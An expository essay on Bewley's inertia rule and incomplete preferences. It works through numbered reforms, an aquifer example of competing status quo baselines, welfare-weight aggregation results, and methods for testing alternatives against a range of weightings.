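# Keeping the status quo when admissible weightings disagree

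## What the inertia rule says and where it comes from

The inertia rule is for decision makers who cannot settle on one way of weighing what is at stake. A finance minister may not know how much a gain to one region counts against a loss to another, and an investor may not know the odds that a borrower will default. Both can perhaps rule out the extreme answers, leaving a range. Under the inertia rule, they keep the status quo (the option that stays in force if no one adopts an alternative) unless some alternative is better on every answer in the range. The rule comes from *Knightian Decision Theory* by the Yale economist Truman Bewley, which appeared as a working paper in 1986 and in a journal in 2002. Economists have since used it to study financial markets, contracts and collective decisions.

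A *weighting* is one way of trading off the considerations at stake, such as a set of weights on different people's welfare or a set of probabilities for different states of the world. The *admissible set* contains every weighting the decision maker regards as acceptable. One option *beats* another if it is strictly better under every admissible weighting. If some admissible weightings favour one option and some favour the other, the two are *unranked*. A decision maker has *incomplete preferences* if some pairs of options are neither ranked nor equally good.

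### Why hold a set of weightings

Economists usually assume completeness, which means that a rational agent comparing any two options judges either that one is better or that they are equally good. Mandler recounts in *Economics without Preferences* that nineteenth-century economists based this assumption on psychology. They supposed that all goods yield a single benefit, pleasure, so a person could compare any two baskets by how much pleasure each gave. Postwar theorists dropped the psychology but kept the assumption, and in Mandler's view they have never explained why a rational person should satisfy it. When goods serve different ends, a person can have conflicting judgments about how they compare. For example, someone comparing two jobs may refuse a much longer commute for a trivial raise, accept it for an enormous one, and find no exact raise in between that makes the jobs equally good.

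A person who stays in their present job because they cannot compare it with another need not think it the better job. If that is right, people who argue that choices reveal preferences overestimate how strongly a choice indicates a ranking. Cettolin and Riedl's *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* also reports some experimental evidence that incomplete preferences exist. In its tasks, certain patterns of choice fit a person with several probabilities in mind but do not fit models that assume completeness.

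Sets of weightings also arise when several people must decide together, even if each is quite certain. Suppose a panel of experts prefers one policy to another only when every member does. According to *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020), under suitable principles for combining the members' judgements, the panel then acts like a single decision maker whose admissible set contains each member's probabilities and all mixtures of them. In policy, people's tastes or interests may conflict as well as their beliefs. Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Social Decisions*, looked for principles to guide society in such cases when beliefs are also imprecise.

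A planner may also lack data. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) gives two reasons for allowing incompleteness in social choice: individuals may be unable to rank some alternatives, or they may rank all of them while the available evidence only partly identifies their preferences. Better surveys could shrink the set only in the second case, where it describes the planner's ignorance.

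### Bewley's theory

Bewley wanted to formalize a distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921. Knight used "risk" for cases where the probabilities are known and "uncertainty" for cases where they are not, and he attributed business profit to entrepreneurs' willingness to make uncertain investments. Dana and Riedel (2012), in *Intertemporal Equilibria with Knightian Uncertainty*, give mortality rates and car accidents as examples of risk, since their frequencies are fairly stable, and the bankruptcy of a particular firm with a middling credit rating as an example of uncertainty.

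The theory starts from a standard framework that Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann published in 1963. In it, an option (an "act") assigns a lottery with known odds to each possible state of the world. The framework therefore includes both of Knight's notions, risk within the lotteries and uncertainty about the states. The usual axioms include completeness, transitivity (if *x* is at least as good as *y*, and *y* as *z*, then *x* is at least as good as *z*) and independence (mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change their ranking). Together with some technical conditions, they imply that the agent ranks options by expected utility, using one utility function and one probability distribution over the states.

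Bewley dropped completeness, and the remaining axioms still lead to a set of probabilities. By independence, only the state-by-state difference between two options matters, so the agent's preferences amount to a list of which differences count as improvements. An improvement remains one when scaled up or down, and by transitivity two improvements add up to another. The improvements therefore form a convex cone, a wedge with its tip at zero. Any closed convex cone is the overlap of a family of half-spaces, and each half-space here contains exactly the differences whose expected value is at least zero under one probability distribution. Completeness would widen the cone into a single half-space, which corresponds to a single distribution. Without completeness the cone can be narrower, and describing it then takes more than one distribution.

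For an agent with utility function *u* and a set *P* of probability distributions, option *x* beats option *y* when

Σ p(s)·u(x(s)) > Σ p(s)·u(y(s)) for every p in P,

where the sum runs over the states *s*, and x(s) is what option *x* delivers in state *s*. Rigotti and Shannon (2005), in *Uncertainty and Risk in Financial Markets*, put the condition in words: one bundle of goods is preferred to another if and only if its expected utility is larger for all the probabilities in the set. If *P* has one member, the theory reduces to ordinary expected utility.

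Equivalently, *x* beats *y* exactly when the expected utility of *x* minus that of *y* is above zero even for the distribution in *P* that makes this difference smallest. Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, write Bewley's preferences in this form, with "at least zero" in place of "above zero" because they define weak preference.

The ranking alone does not settle what to do with unranked options, so Bewley added inertia as a separate assumption. The assumption is that there is a status quo and that the agent accepts an alternative only if it is preferred to the status quo. Much of the theory depends on this assumption, and the central problem in the published version, *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), is to make it precise and defend its rationality. Bewley offers three versions of it there. In the later *Knightian decision theory and econometric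 inferences* (2011), the decision maker still leaves the status quo only if the change raises the expected payoff under every distribution in the set. That paper also links the set to ordinary statistics, because in a standard regression model a suitable set of prior beliefs generates estimates with the same properties as a confidence region.

An agent who never accepted any alternative would satisfy the "only if" condition. Later writers often rule this out by adding the converse. In *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020), for example, the agent chooses an alternative over the default if and only if it is preferred. The inertia rule in this report also includes both conditions, so the decision maker leaves the status quo when an alternative is preferred to it.

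Dana and Riedel explain why a theory of markets needs the inertia assumption. In an ordinary market equilibrium, traders with incomplete preferences can end up with holdings that they cannot compare with their initial ones, and it is hard to see why they would have traded. Dana and Riedel call this "unmotivated betting". Inertia excludes it by requiring that any trader who moves away from the initial holdings prefer the new ones. Even with this requirement, Dana and Riedel's model usually has many equilibria.

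### Four reforms

The same test applies to the interests of different people. Take two groups, A and B, and write each reform as a pair of numbers, the change in A's welfare followed by the change in B's. The status quo is (0, 0). The decision maker puts weight *w* on A and 1 − *w* on B, and regards every *w* from 0.3 to 0.7 as acceptable. A reform (a, b) is then worth

w·a + (1 − w)·b,

and it beats the status quo if this is above zero for every *w* in the range. Since the value changes in a straight line as *w* moves, its lowest point always lies at one end of the range, and two calculations are enough. For Reform 1, which gives A four units and costs B one, the value at *w* = 0.3 is 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5. At *w* = 0.7 it is 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 1 = 2.5.

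| Reform | Change for A, B | Value at w = 0.3 | Value at w = 0.7 | Against the status quo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (+4, −1) | +0.5 | +2.5 | beats it |
| 2 | (+6, −4) | −1.0 | +3.0 | unranked |
| 3 | (−1, +4) | +2.5 | +0.5 | beats it |
| 4 | (−4, +6) | +3.0 | −1.0 | unranked |

If only one of these reforms is available, the inertia rule is to adopt it if it is Reform 1 or 3 and to keep the status quo if it is Reform 2 or 4. Reforms 1 and 3 are unranked against each other, so when both are available, the rule gives a reason to leave the status quo but doesn't determine which of them should replace it.

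Under this range of weights, a loss of one unit to either group is justified only if the other group gains more than 7/3 units, or about 2.33. Reform 1 passes because A gains four units for each unit B loses, while Reform 2 fails because A gains only 1.5. A decision maker with the single weight 0.5 would trade units one for one and accept all four reforms. Mandler similarly describes people who cannot pin down a trade-off as having a band of valuations, with a small loss of a good mattering more than an equally small gain.

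Reform 2 does better than the status quo at every weight above 0.4, which is three quarters of the range. This makes no difference under the inertia rule, because the admissible set only lists acceptable weightings, without indicating which are likelier or more reasonable. A decision maker with that information could average over the range and have a complete ranking again. One disagreement between defenders and critics of the rule is whether people have such information.

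The wider the range, the harder it is for a reform to beat the status quo. *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon, 2018) uses the size of the set to measure how incomplete an agent's preferences are. If *w* could lie anywhere from 0 to 1, a reform would have to benefit both groups to beat the status quo. This is the Pareto standard, and none of the four reforms would meet it.

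In the example, inertia rules out options that incomplete preferences alone would allow. An option is *undominated* if no other available option beats it. When the choice is between the status quo and Reform 2, both are undominated, so an agent who only had to choose an undominated option could take either. Inertia requires the agent to keep the status quo. When all five options are available, the four reforms are undominated and the status quo is not, since Reforms 1 and 3 beat it. But Reform 2 still does not beat the status quo, so under Bewley's assumption the agent cannot move to it.

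Authors treat borderline cases differently. If Reform 2 gave each group one more unit, it would become (+7, −3), which is worth exactly zero at *w* = 0.3 and more at every higher weight. The definition above follows Bewley in requiring a strict gain under every weighting, so this reform does not beat the status quo. Dana and Riedel would count it as strictly preferred, because it is worse under no weighting and better under at least one, and their traders could accept it. Rigotti and Shannon require only weak preference, so their traders could even move to something exactly as good as what they have. The difference rarely matters in practice, because extending the range even slightly below 0.3 makes the reform unranked.

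### From probabilities to people

The weights *w* and 1 − *w* play the same role in the formulas as probabilities do in Bewley's theory. Suppose a farmer must decide whether to plant a new crop that would bring a gain of 6 in a wet season and a loss of 4 in a dry one, and thinks the probability of a wet season is between 0.3 and 0.7. The calculation uses the same numbers as the one for Reform 2, and the crop is unranked against planting nothing new.

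The farmer's situation is nevertheless very different from the minister's. Only one season will come, so the farmer will either gain 6 or lose 4, whereas under Reform 2 A is certain to gain 6 and B is certain to lose 4. The farmer can also consult a forecast, or wait a year and learn something about the climate, and the range may narrow. Nothing that happens after the reform will show that the right weight on A was 0.35. Arguments about fairness might persuade the minister to narrow the range, but they are a different kind of evidence, and people who have heard them all may still disagree. The minister's numbers also need more support, because a weight on A's welfare relative to B's has a definite meaning only if both people's welfare is measured on a common scale. The farmer compares only the farmer's own gains and losses.

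Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2012), in *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, make a related distinction between "indecisiveness in beliefs" and "indecisiveness in tastes". Bewley's model captures indecisiveness in beliefs, with one utility function and many probability distributions. They model indecisiveness in tastes with one probability distribution and many utility functions. A minister with a range of welfare weights is closer to this second model, since each weight yields a different utility function for society.

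In 1955, John Harsanyi showed that society must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities, with fixed, non-negative weights, under two assumptions. The first is that individuals and society all have complete preferences of the expected-utility kind, and the second is that society weakly prefers one option to another whenever everyone does. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon dropped the requirement of completeness. If each individual still has complete preferences but society does not, the single list of weights becomes a convex set of lists, meaning that any mixture of two admissible lists is also admissible. For two groups, the range from 0.3 to 0.7 is such a set. Their theorem does not determine how wide the set should be. At one extreme it contains a single list, as in Harsanyi's result, and at the other society can rank two options only when everyone agrees on their ranking.

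So a minister can justifiably use Bewley's mathematics, but the case for inertia carries over less easily. A farmer who declines an uncertain crop forgoes a gain and avoids a loss that would both have been the farmer's own. When a minister declines Reform 2, A forgoes the gain and B avoids the loss.

### Unranked, equally good and biased towards the present

Unranked options differ from tied ones, although in both cases the decision maker has no preference for either. If Reform 2 and the status quo were equally good, adding half a unit for each group to Reform 2 would make it better than the status quo. But the result, (+6.5, −3.5), is worth −0.5 at *w* = 0.3 and +3.5 at *w* = 0.7, so it is still unranked. The addition must exceed a full unit per group before the reform beats the status quo. Mandler makes the general point that if someone cannot compare two alternatives, improving one of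 them need not make it superior to the other. True ties are very rare under a range of weights, because a reform is exactly as good as (0, 0) at every *w* from 0.3 to 0.7 only if it leaves both groups exactly where they are.

Treating unranked options as tied also leads to contradictions. Nakamura and Yanagita contrast Bewley's preferences, which are transitive but incomplete, with "justifiable" preferences, under which one option is at least as good as another if at least one admissible weighting supports it. An agent with justifiable preferences can compare any two options, and regards Reform 2 and the status quo as equally good because each is supported by some weighting. By the same test, the status quo is at least as good as the improved version of Reform 2. Transitivity would then make Reform 2 at least as good as its improved version, which is false because both groups do better under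 the improved one. Justifiable preferences are therefore complete but not transitive.

The inertia rule differs from status quo bias. *Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion* (Ortoleva, 2008), which derives a rule like Bewley's from assumptions about behaviour, describes status quo bias as a tendency to attach additional value to the option one already has. The inertia rule adds no such value. Suppose that Reform 2 is already in force and someone proposes going back to (0, 0). The change is worth +1 at *w* = 0.3 and −3 at *w* = 0.7, so the two options are still unranked, and the decision maker now keeps Reform 2. The new starting point changes the choice without changing how the options compare. The rule also differs from simple pessimism. An agent who compared only the lowest value of each option would go back to (0, 0), because Reform 2 is worth −1 at its worst and (0,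 0) is worth 0.

In *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, Mandler (2004) uses incomplete preferences to explain why people are reluctant to trade what they own. Behavioural economists usually explain this reluctance by letting preferences change with ownership. The same person with different possessions then becomes, in effect, a series of different agents, so it is impossible to tell whether a decision leaves that person better or worse off. If preferences are incomplete instead, they can stay fixed, and keeping what one has is consistent with self-interest.

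The two explanations can be hard to tell apart from a few choices. A minister might give both groups a weight of 0.5, so that Reforms 1 and 3 are worth 1.5 and Reforms 2 and 4 are worth 1, but add a bonus of 1.2 to whatever is in force. This minister accepts Reforms 1 and 3 and refuses Reforms 2 and 4, just as someone following the inertia rule would. But Reform 2 is an improvement by the minister's own weighting, and the minister refuses it only because of the bonus. A bonus of 2 would reveal the difference, because the minister would then also refuse Reform 1, even though it is better than the status quo at every weight from 0.3 to 0.7.

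## Choosing the status quo and the set of weightings

If the acceptable weights on A range from 0.3 to 0.7, the minister keeps whichever of (0, 0) and Reform 2 is in force. If the lowest acceptable weight were 0.41, the minister would move from (0, 0) to Reform 2. So the choices of status quo and range determine the outcome in many cases before anyone tests an option.

### Four candidates for the status quo

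An individual's status quo is what they will have after declining every offer. Economists who model markets equate it with the person's initial holdings. This works in a model where bonds and houses stay as they are until someone trades them, but less well for a tenant whose lease ends in June. The tenant has a flat today but will have none in July if they decline every offer.

For a society, the status quo is what will happen if the body in charge adopts nothing. That depends on the law, on how existing programmes run and on how other people respond, so someone has to forecast it. People use the phrase for at least four things: what everyone has now, the continuation of present policy, the outcome the law prescribes if no one decides, and the option chosen last time. In a stable world with permanent laws, the four are the same.

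The possible choices of status quo can differ widely when conditions are deteriorating. Suppose two groups of farmers pump water from the same aquifer. Group A has shallow wells, group B has deep ones, and each now has a welfare of 10. Permits limit the pumping, but the water table is falling anyway. If the limits continue, average welfare over the next ten years will be 4 for A and 8 for B, or (4, 8). The permits lapse at the end of the year unless the water council renews them. Without them, B would pump freely and A's wells would dry up sooner, giving (2, 11). In the last drought the council chose a temporary ration that fell mainly on B, and the same ration would now give (9, 3). Someone proposes a reservoir, largely at B's expense, that would give (8, 7).

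| Candidate for the status quo | Welfare of A, B | Change from building the reservoir | Value at w = 0.3 | Value at w = 0.7 | The reservoir |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present holdings | (10, 10) | (−2, −3) | −2.7 | −2.3 | is worse |
| Present policy continued | (4, 8) | (+4, −1) | +0.5 | +2.5 | beats it |
| Legal default | (2, 11) | (+6, −4) | −1.0 | +3.0 | is unranked |
| Option chosen last time | (9, 3) | (−1, +4) | +2.5 | +0.5 | beats it |

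The reservoir and the range of weights are the same in every row, so the results differ only because of the baseline. Present holdings are the least suitable baseline here because nobody can keep them, even if policy stays the same. The reservoir appears to harm both groups when compared with (10, 10), but a council that rejects it for that reason will get one of the declining outcomes, not (10, 10).

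Under the inertia rule's definition, the council's status quo is that the permits lapse. Renewing them is a proposal, and it changes welfare by (+2, −3). That is worth −1.5 at *w* = 0.3 and +0.5 at *w* = 0.7, so renewal is unranked too. If renewal and the reservoir are the only alternatives, then under the inertia rule, the council should adopt neither, and the limits on pumping end. If permits had renewed automatically by statute, the status quo would have been (4, 8), and the council would have built the reservoir.

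The council might reply that legislators often set an expiry date to force a review, without thinking that letting the policy lapse would be a safe fallback. This is a fair reason to treat present policy as the baseline, but the council should then say that it must vote to preserve this status quo. The option chosen last time has a weaker claim here, because the council chose the ration for a drought that has ended. Choosing among the four candidates does not settle whether the starting distribution is fair.

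The forecast also needs a time horizon. In its first year a reservoir may be only a cost, while the wells still deliver almost as much as before. Over thirty years the comparison could be very different. Designers of cautious AI systems face a similar choice when they decide whether to measure a system's effects against the starting state or an inaction baseline.

A deteriorating status quo is usually also uncertain. Suppose that continuing to pump is worth 10 in total if the aquifer holds out and 0 if it fails, and that the chance of its holding out is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7. The expected value of continuing is then between 3 and 7. An alternative worth 6 for certain falls within that range, so the two options are unranked and the inertia rule favours continuing to pump. When options are unranked, the rule favours whichever is already in force, even if it is a gamble and the alternative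 is certain.

### Where a range of welfare weights can come from

The range from 0.3 to 0.7 also needs a source. It may arise because people can compare each other's welfare only roughly. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, observed that the literature had concentrated on two extremes. Alfred Marshall had treated individual welfare as fully comparable, and Lionel Robbins had treated it as not comparable at all. Many ordinary judgments require something in between, so Sen developed a continuum of intermediate assumptions.

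In a Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) gave the example of the emperor Nero, whose gain from the burning of Rome was surely smaller than the combined losses of the other Romans. Anyone can accept this without putting Nero's welfare and everyone else's on one exact scale. Suppose Nero gained 100 units and half a million others lost one unit each. Preventing the fire is then better as long as one unit for Nero counts for less than 5,000 units for anyone else, and it is hard to imagine an evaluator who would admit a weighting that high.

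*Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2010) describes Sen's formal model, in which society adds up everyone's welfare with weights but knows only that the list of weights lies in a convex cone. Multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change any ranking, so for two groups the cone amounts to a range for *w*. Full comparability fixes one exchange rate between A's welfare and B's, while no comparability allows every rate. With a range in between, society can rank more pairs of options than under the Pareto standard, but fewer than with a utilitarian sum that uses exact weights.

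Rough comparisons are often enough to settle a policy question. Pivato's examples include whether to move wealth from the extremely rich to the extremely poor, and whether to quarantine a few people to protect millions from a deadly plague. Rough comparisons can't settle questions where the people concerned are in similar circumstances.

The evaluator must also decide what to compare. Sen warns against relying only on pleasure or satisfied desires, because people who have been poor or oppressed for a long time may adjust their desires to what they can get, so these measures can understate their deprivation. Some evaluators therefore look at resources, or at what people are able to do and be. Disagreement about what to compare affects the figures as well as *w*. A reform might give A four units of reported satisfaction but eight units on an index of health and education, so the council would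 have to repeat the test with each measure's figures.

Evaluators who disagree can produce a range of weights even if none of them is unsure. Sen notes in the lecture that if comparisons between people are matters of opinion or value, combining different people's comparisons looks like a social choice problem itself. A simple answer is to accept a judgment only when every evaluator shares it. As with the panel of experts, the admissible set then includes every mixture of their weights. If three evaluators put the weight on A at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the middle one makes no difference, and neither would ten more at 0.5. However, a fourth evaluator at 0.1 would change the result for many reforms. Whoever appoints the panel's most extreme members therefore largely decides how strong the inertia will be.

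### What the aggregation theorem allows

Neither rough comparison nor disagreement explains why society should use a weighted sum. Harsanyi's theorem gives a reason when people have complete preferences, and Danan and colleagues extended it to people with incomplete preferences.

Their theorem concerns lotteries over a finite set of outcomes. Each individual has a ranking of the lotteries, and so does society. These rankings are transitive and continuous and satisfy independence, but they need not be complete. Continuity means roughly that a ranking that holds at every step of a sequence of lotteries also holds at its limit. Each ranking corresponds to a convex set of utility functions, which plays the same role as Bewley's set of probabilities. The remaining substantive assumption is the Pareto principle, Harsanyi's requirement that society weakly prefer one option to another whenever every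 individual does. The theorem also needs a technical condition, which holds, for instance, if all individuals agree clearly enough on the ranking of at least one pair of lotteries.

It follows that each of society's utility functions has the form

u₀ = θ₁u₁ + θ₂u₂ + … + θₙuₙ + γ,

where each uᵢ comes from person *i*'s own set, no weight θᵢ is negative, and the constant γ has no effect on the ranking. The ban on negative weights depends on the full Pareto principle. If society only has to be indifferent whenever everyone is indifferent, each person can enter the sum twice, once with a positive weight on one utility function and once with a negative weight on another. Society could then count some of a person's own judgments against an option.

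The theorem allows zero weights even under the full principle, so it does not guarantee that everyone counts. It also does not supply the common scale of welfare that the weights need. Doubling the numbers on A's welfare scale while halving A's weight leaves every ranking unchanged, and Danan notes in slides on the subject that Harsanyi's weights are almost arbitrary unless the utility functions are fixed.

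When individuals are themselves undecided, it may even be impossible to list the weights separately from the utility functions. In one of the paper's examples, the first person has one utility function and the second has a set of them that runs between two. Society also has a set of functions. At one end, it puts weight 3/4 on the first person and 1/4 on the second, using one of the second person's two functions. At the other end, it reverses the weights and uses the second person's other function. The set does not include either pair of weights combined with the function from the opposite end. A planner therefore cannot describe society's view by stating a range of weights first and looking up people's welfare afterwards, because the weight on the second person depends on which of that person's utility functions is in use.

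The theorem also takes people's preferences as given, whereas a constitution has to work for whatever preferences they turn out to have. Danan's *Partial utilitarianism* proves that when preferences can vary in this way and may be incomplete, social preferences cannot satisfy all the axioms of expected utility while respecting both the Pareto principle and independence of irrelevant alternatives.

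### People who reserve judgment

The Pareto principle applies only when everyone can compare the options, so it does not apply if some people think a reform better than the status quo and the rest cannot compare the two. Even then, everyone agrees in not thinking the status quo at least as good as the reform. In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, Kurata and Nakamura (2026) propose that society should respect this agreement too. Their Pareto* principle requires that if no individual regards one option as at least as good as another, society must not do so either.

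Under the ordinary principle, every utility function in society's set must be a weighted sum of functions that individuals hold. Under Pareto*, if the individuals' functions all agree on the ranking of at least one pair of outcomes, then for every combination of individual functions, society's set must include at least one weighted sum of them. Society therefore cannot discard a utility function that everyone finds plausible, which it could do under the ordinary principle alone.

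The same results apply to a panel whose members are unsure about the weight on A. If one member accepts weights from 0.3 to 0.5 and another accepts weights from 0.4 to 0.7, the ordinary principle keeps the panel's range within 0.3 to 0.7. Pareto* requires the range to include every weight from 0.4 to 0.5, because both members accept those weights. The panel can choose any range between these limits. If one member is certain of 0.3 and the other of 0.7, a single compromise weight of 0.5 satisfies both principles. Disagreement between confident members does not by itself require a wide range, so a panel that uses the whole span from 0.3 to 0.7 is choosing to give each member a veto.

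Respecting silence is riskier when the uncertainty is about facts. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) describes two politicians, Ann and Bob, who both think the probability of a state of the world is between 0.2 and 0.8. The status quo gives each of them 0. A reform gives Ann 30 in that state and −70 otherwise, and gives Bob the reverse. Ann expects to gain 10 from the reform if the probability is 0.8, and Bob expects to gain 10 if it is 0.2. So neither regards the status quo as at least as good as the reform, and under Pareto* society must not either. But in both states one of them gains 30 and the other loses 70, so the reform is worse than the status quo if their payoffs are weighted equally. They appear to agree only because each relies on a different probability.

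Kurata and Nakamura prove that this problem is general. If people's tastes are sufficiently diverse, society can satisfy Pareto* while giving weight to several people's tastes only when those people share a single probability distribution. Otherwise one person's tastes must decide everything. The result is much milder if Pareto* covers only options over which people's tastes do not conflict. Suppose the reform would now give Ann and Bob each a gain of 30 in the first state and a loss of 70 in the second. Ann puts the probability of the first state between 0.6 and 0.8, and Bob puts it between 0.2 and 0.3. The reform breaks even at 0.7, so neither of them can say it is at least as good as the status quo. Under the rule in *Robust Social Decisions*, society could still adopt the single probability 0.8, which Ann accepts, and approve the reform. The restricted version of Pareto* rules this out,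 because society must also use some probability between Bob's 0.3 and Ann's 0.6.

### How the width of the set governs inertia

None of these principles selects one range, so it helps to know how much depends on the choice. Suppose a change gains A an amount *a* and costs B an amount *b*, both above zero. At weight *w* the change is worth

w·a − (1 − w)·b,

which rises as *w* rises. The least favourable weight is therefore the lowest one in the set, *l*, and the change beats the status quo exactly when l·a is greater than (1 − l)·b. Dividing both sides by l·b gives the condition

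a/b > (1 − l)/l.

| Lowest weight on A, l | a/b must exceed | Gain to A that justifies a loss of 10 to B | Reform 1 (a/b = 4) | Reform 2 (a/b = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | more than 10 | passes | passes |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | more than 15 | passes | fails, worth exactly 0 at l |
| 0.3 | 2.33 | more than 23.3 | passes | fails |
| 0.1 | 9 | more than 90 | fails | fails |

The threshold rises faster as *l* falls. Lowering *l* from 0.5 to 0.4 raises it by only 0.5, while lowering *l* from 0.2 to 0.1 raises it from 4 to 9. At *l* = 0.01 it is 99. Disagreement about whether to admit a more extreme weighting can therefore matter far more when *l* is already small than when it is near 0.5, even if the weighting would lower *l* by the same amount.

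The highest weight, *h*, matters only for changes that favour B. For these changes, B's gain divided by A's loss must exceed h/(1 − h).

If the set contains every weight from 0 to 1, the test becomes the Pareto standard, and only changes that harm nobody can pass. At *w* = 0 the change is worth −b, however much A gains, and at *w* = 1 any loss to A likewise makes the change fail. A change that helps one group and leaves the other unaffected also fails the strict test, but it passes if the set excludes 0 and 1.

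The same calculation works for many people. Suppose a unit of benefit or harm to one person may count up to *k* times as much as a unit to any other, and every list of weights within that limit is admissible. The list least favourable to a change gives each loser *k* times the weight of each gainer, so the change passes when the total gain is more than *k* times the total loss. With two groups and the range from 0.3 to 0.7, *k* is 7/3. At *k* = 9, a programme with eight units of benefit for each unit of harm fails, even if the benefits go to thousands of people and the harm to one.

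### Checking the set

A set of weightings is probably too wide if it leaves easy cases unranked. Before looking at the proposal, evaluators can write down a few changes that they all regard as clear improvements, such as disaster relief that costs wealthy taxpayers a little and saves other people from ruin. If the set doesn't rank one of these above the status quo, someone should be able to defend the weighting that blocks it by saying who holds it and why. The lack of a refutation is not a sufficient defence, since even a weight as extreme as 0.001 has not been refuted.

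A set of weightings is too narrow if it omits one that every evaluator accepts, an omission that Pareto* rules out. It may also be too narrow if it ranks nearly everything while informed people still disagree. Evaluators can look for the most reasonable objector to a reform that passed and ask whether that person's weight is outside the range because of an argument or because nobody consulted them.

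A range chosen to protect a favoured result is harder to detect. It helps to calculate the weight at which the proposal breaks even, b/(a + b). For Reform 2 this is 0.4, so a minister can block the reform by setting the lower limit at 0.39 or secure it by setting the limit at 0.41. A limit this close to the break-even weight is suspicious if the minister set it after seeing the proposal.

Swapping the groups provides another check. If the weight on A can range from 0.3 to 0.9, a change that favours A needs a ratio of gain to loss above 2.33, while one that favours B needs a ratio above 9. There may be a good reason for the difference, such as A being much poorer. But whoever proposes the range should be willing to keep it when the next reform benefits A at B's expense.

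People can also protect a favoured result through their choice of status quo. Repeating the test with each plausible status quo will reveal this. In the aquifer case, an opponent of the reservoir can protect their preferred result without disputing anyone's welfare weights, simply by insisting that the permits' expiry date defines the status quo.

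## Testing the alternatives and choosing when several pass

Once the minister has fixed the status quo and the range of weights, testing the alternatives is mostly arithmetic. For each alternative, the minister should:

1. Subtract the status quo from it, group by group, to get the change in each group's welfare.
2. Find the lowest weighted value of this change over the admissible set.
3. Keep the alternative if this lowest gain is above zero, and discard it otherwise.

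If several alternatives survive, the minister needs a further way of choosing among them, which Bewley's rule does not supply.

The test must subtract the status quo from the alternative before finding the lowest value over the weights. In the aquifer case, take the legal default (2, 11) as the status quo and the reservoir (8, 7) as the alternative. Over weights on A from 0.3 to 0.7, the reservoir's lowest value is 7.3 and the status quo's is 4.7. A council that compared only these two numbers would build the reservoir. But the reservoir is at its lowest at *w* = 0.3 and the status quo at *w* = 0.7, so the council would be judging the two options by different weights. At *w* = 0.3 the status quo is worth 8.3, one unit more than the reservoir, which is why the change (+6, −4) has a lowest gain of −1.

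### Why it is enough to check the corners

With more than two groups, the corners of the admissible set replace the two ends of the range. Suppose there are three groups, A, B and C, whose weights add up to one, and each group must get a weight of at least 0.2. The admissible set is then a triangle, and each corner gives 0.6 to one group and 0.2 to each of the others. A reform that changes welfare by (+4, +1, −2) is worth 2.2 at A's corner, 1.0 at B's and −0.2 at C's, so it fails.

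The minister needs to check only the three corners of the triangle. Every other weighting in it is a mixture of the corners, and the reform's value there is the same mixture of its values at the corners, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. This works for any polytope, which is a bounded set defined by finitely many linear constraints. As *Improved linear programming methods for checking avoiding sure loss* (2018) notes for sets of probabilities, such a set has finitely many corners, though there is no fixed limit on how many. If the only constraints are a minimum weight for each group, there is at most one corner per group.

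A new constraint can remove a corner and change the result. If A is the poorest group, the minister might decide that C should never count for more than A. This replaces C's corner with (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), where the reform is worth 1.0. That is now its lowest gain, so it passes. When there are too many corners to list, a computer can find the lowest gain by linear programming, the standard method for minimizing a weighted sum under linear constraints. If the set has a curved boundary, a finite list of corners is not enough, and the minister has to minimize the gain over the whole set.

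### When two reforms pass

Reforms 1 and 3, the changes of (+4, −1) and (−1, +4), both pass with a lowest gain of 0.5. The minister can discard any passing option that another option beats. For example, a reform of (+3, −1) passes with a lowest gain of 0.2, but Reform 1 beats it. At least one passing option always remains, because any option that beats a passing option must also beat the status quo. This step does not settle the choice between Reforms 1 and 3, because neither beats the other.

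Economists who study status quo bias have proposed a second stage for such cases. In *Rational choice with status quo bias* (2005), Masatlioglu and Ok extended the standard theory of choice to people who favour their current option. Their *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments* (2013) gave a simpler and more general version. In the first stage, the agent eliminates every option that is not clearly appealing from the standpoint of the status quo. In the second, the agent chooses the remaining option with the highest utility, using a utility function that does not depend on the status quo. If there is no status quo, the agent maximizes utility over all the options. If the first stage eliminates every alternative, the agent keeps the status quo.

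The first stage can range from no constraint to never leaving the status quo. It becomes much more like Bewley's test under a stronger assumption about status quo bias, that an agent who would choose an option when something else is the status quo would choose only that option if it were the status quo. Masatlioglu and Ok show that, with finitely many options, the agent then behaves as if there were a list of criteria. An option passes if it is at least as good as the status quo on every criterion, and the agent picks the passing option with the highest total score.

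Suppose the minister's two criteria are a reform's values at *w* = 0.3 and at *w* = 0.7. Reform 1 scores 0.5 and 2.5, Reform 3 scores 2.5 and 0.5, and both total 3. If the scores at *w* = 0.7 counted double, Reform 1 would win by 5.5 to 3.5. Doubling them does not change which reforms pass, because it cannot turn a gain into a loss. So the minister needs an exchange rate between the criteria to choose among the passing reforms in the second stage, though not to test them in the first. But the minister began with a range of weights because no exact weight was available.

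### A single weight or a smaller range

Ortoleva applies the same idea to uncertainty and derives the set of probabilities from assumptions about behaviour. The agent has a complete ranking of the options for each possible status quo, and another for when there is none. Three axioms are central. *Status quo bias* means that if the agent finds *g* at least as good as *f*, either when *f* is the status quo or when there is none, then the agent strictly prefers *g* to *f* when *g* is the status quo. *Independence* means that mixing the status quo and an alternative with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not affect whether the agent switches to the alternative. *Status quo irrelevance* means that if two options are both good enough to replace the status quo, the agent ranks them as if there were no status quo.

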